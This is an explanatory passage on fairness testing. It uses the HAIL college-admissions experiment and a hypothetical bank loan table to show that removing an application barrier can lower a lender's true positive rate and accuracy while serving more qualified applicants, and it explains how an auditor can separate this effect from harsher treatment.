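Removing a barrier can make the results of a fairness test look worse. In the HAIL experiment, the university accepted about 596 students from the group that received the guarantee and about 309 from a group of nearly equal size that received the usual brochures. But it accepted a smaller share of applicants from the guarantee group, 45.6 percent compared with 52.5 percent.

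The same thing could happen in the first bank example. Suppose the bank simplifies its form, and another 200 people from group 2 who would repay apply. They have less paperwork than earlier applicants, so the bank approves only half of them. Another 200 from group 2 who would default also apply, and the bank approves 10 percent of them, as before. Nothing changes in group 1.

| | Before | After |
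|---|---|---|
| Group 2's qualified applicants | 200 | 400 |
| Approved | 150 | 250 |
| True positive rate, group 1 | 75% | 75% |
| True positive rate, group 2 | 75% | 62.5% |
| Correct decisions, both groups | 82.5% | 79.4% |
| Service rate, group 2 | 30% | 50% |
| Exclusion gap | 30 points | 10 points |

The bank used to satisfy equal opportunity and now violates it by 12.5 points. Its model has also become less accurate. But the bank serves 100 more qualified people, nobody has lost a loan, and the exclusion gap has shrunk by two thirds.

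The lower true positive rate still matters, because the bank is refusing 100 of the new applicants who would repay. It could ask new applicants for other evidence, such as rent receipts, and approve some uncertain cases to learn who repays. Refusals also hurt applicants. Michigan's admissions office worried about giving students "false hopes", and many of the students least likely to attend a selective college applied because of HAIL and were rejected.

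To tell this bank from one that has become harsher towards group 2, an auditor can calculate the true positive rate separately for the kinds of applicant who were already applying. In this example it is still 75 percent, so the new applicants explain the whole drop. If a regulator looked only at the overall rate, the bank could pass the test again by bringing back the old form.
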